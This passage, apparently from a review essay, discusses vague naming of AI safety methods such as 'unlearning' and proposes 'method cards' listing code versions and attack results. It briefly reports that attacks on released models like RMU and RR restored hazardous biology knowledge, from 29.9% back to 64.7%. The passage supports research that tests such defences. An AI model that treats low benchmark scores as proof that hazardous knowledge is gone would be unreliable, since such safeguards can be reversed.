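Clearer terms may not spread if vague ones are more useful to the people who choose them. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that this is true of words such as "hallucination", "reasoning" and "agent". Each has a familiar meaning that makes a system sound impressive or humanlike, and a narrow technical meaning that speakers can fall back on when challenged. The researchers call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". Speakers can do this without intending to deceive, because ambiguous terms can still help them get funding, publicity and publications.

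"Unlearning" could work the same way, since it suggests that knowledge is gone even when the only evidence is a low test score. Some researchers state the limits openly, as Turani and colleagues did for GUARD-IT. But LaCroix and colleagues think caveats and footnotes are not enough when an author can foresee that outsiders will take the word in its everyday sense.

Their argument rests on close readings of examples, and they do not measure whether ambiguous names bring more money or citations. They cite a study that found people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, and suggested that companies might benefit from marketing it to these people. This supports the idea of a commercial incentive, but it is weak evidence about why a research group would choose "unlearning" over "suppression", which habit could also explain.

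Drew McDermott made the same complaint in the 1970s. He criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", and suggested using meaningless labels such as "G0034" until they could show that the part deserved its name. LaCroix and colleagues give much the same advice half a century later, so appeals to self-discipline have probably not achieved much.

### Records that do not depend on names

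Releasing modified models would help even if the terminology stayed the same, because other researchers could test the models directly. For instance, Che and colleagues attacked the public RR model without having to decide whether it was an example of unlearning or refusal training. However, releasing a model isn't always safe, because an attacker who has the weights may be able to restore the hazardous knowledge.

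Readers can answer most questions about what a method does from its released code, as long as the paper cites the exact version. Each saved version in a code repository, called a commit, has its own identifier. Citing it would show whether a result came from CUT or RMU, or which of the two published training schedules for circuit breakers the designers used. It would also have made the software problem in Hossain and Kagal's test of WISE traceable, though it would not have prevented it.

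Shared benchmarks let readers compare methods regardless of their names, but benchmarks can change too, as WMDP's set of questions has. Papers therefore need to state the version of the benchmark as well as the version of the method. A shared benchmark can also give false reassurance if everyone who uses it leaves out the same attack.

A "method card" could bring this information together on one page. AI developers already publish model cards, which summarise a model's intended uses and test results, and a method card would do the same for an intervention. A card for the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested might read:

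| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Method and version | RMU, with the commit of the code |
| Original model | Zephyr-7B |
| What changes, and when | Weights, once, before use |
| How the change is computed | Fine-tuning towards a fixed random direction on the forget set |
| Data | Names and versions of the forget set and retain set |
| Result without an attack | 29.9% on hazardous biology, down from 64.4% |
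| Result after the strongest attack tried | 64.7% |

The last row would do more to prevent a false sense of security than replacing the word "unlearning" would. A card can still mislead readers if its author tried only weak attacks, so it would also need to list the attacks tried.

### A standard vocabulary in health psychology

Health psychologists faced a similar problem with techniques for helping people to stop smoking or exercise more. Two trials could use "behavioural counselling" to mean quite different things, or use "self-monitoring" and "daily diaries" to mean the same thing. *The Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy (v1) of 93 Hierarchically Clustered Techniques* (Michie et al., 2013) gave each technique a standard label and definition. Six researchers then used these to classify the techniques in 85 descriptions of interventions. Agreement was good for 23 of the 26 techniques that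 came up at least five times.

Improving the descriptions themselves proved harder. For *Reporting behaviour change interventions* (2016), Wood and colleagues asked people to watch videos of stop-smoking sessions and describe what the counsellors did. Having the taxonomy did not make their descriptions clearer or easier to replicate. Training people to use it lowered the ratings of their descriptions in one experiment and raised them in another. A list of standard terms for AI techniques might likewise help trained reviewers classify methods without making papers clearer.

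### Objections to standard names

A young field may need loose names. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences normally begin with inexact terms and that metaphors can be productive. For example, psychological ideas about reward influenced learning algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. Gekker and colleagues also warn that standardising too early can suppress useful differences in approach. These are arguments against requiring everyone to use one definition of "unlearning", but not against asking researchers to state which definition they use in each paper.

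Taxonomies also go out of date quickly and introduce new terms. Readers of the six-dimensional taxonomy have to learn labels such as "Version-Persistent" and "Fused Composition", and its list of abbreviations gives two meanings each for "CPT" and "RAFT". Its designers expect to need new categories for AI agents that modify themselves, and are considering another entry for how much access a person has to the model. Gekker and colleagues suggest a glossary that changes with usage. This would stay more current, but it would need dated versions so that readers could tell which definition an older paper had used.

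People who want to solve a problem may find a method more easily if its name states its aim. The taxonomy describes the goal as the natural starting point for most practitioners, but includes no measurements of how they search. A title search may still miss relevant papers because some authors emphasise the attack instead of the aim. Authors could keep the aim in the title and put the mechanism in the abstract, so that people can search by either.

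A final objection is that experts may read the method section and ignore the name. LaCroix and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that AI's problematic terms do no harm as long as specialists use them among themselves. But specialists do make mistakes. One paper treated CUT and RMU as the same method, and Dung and Mai described all of representation engineering as fine-tuning. Nobody has counted how often these errors occur or how often they change a conclusion.
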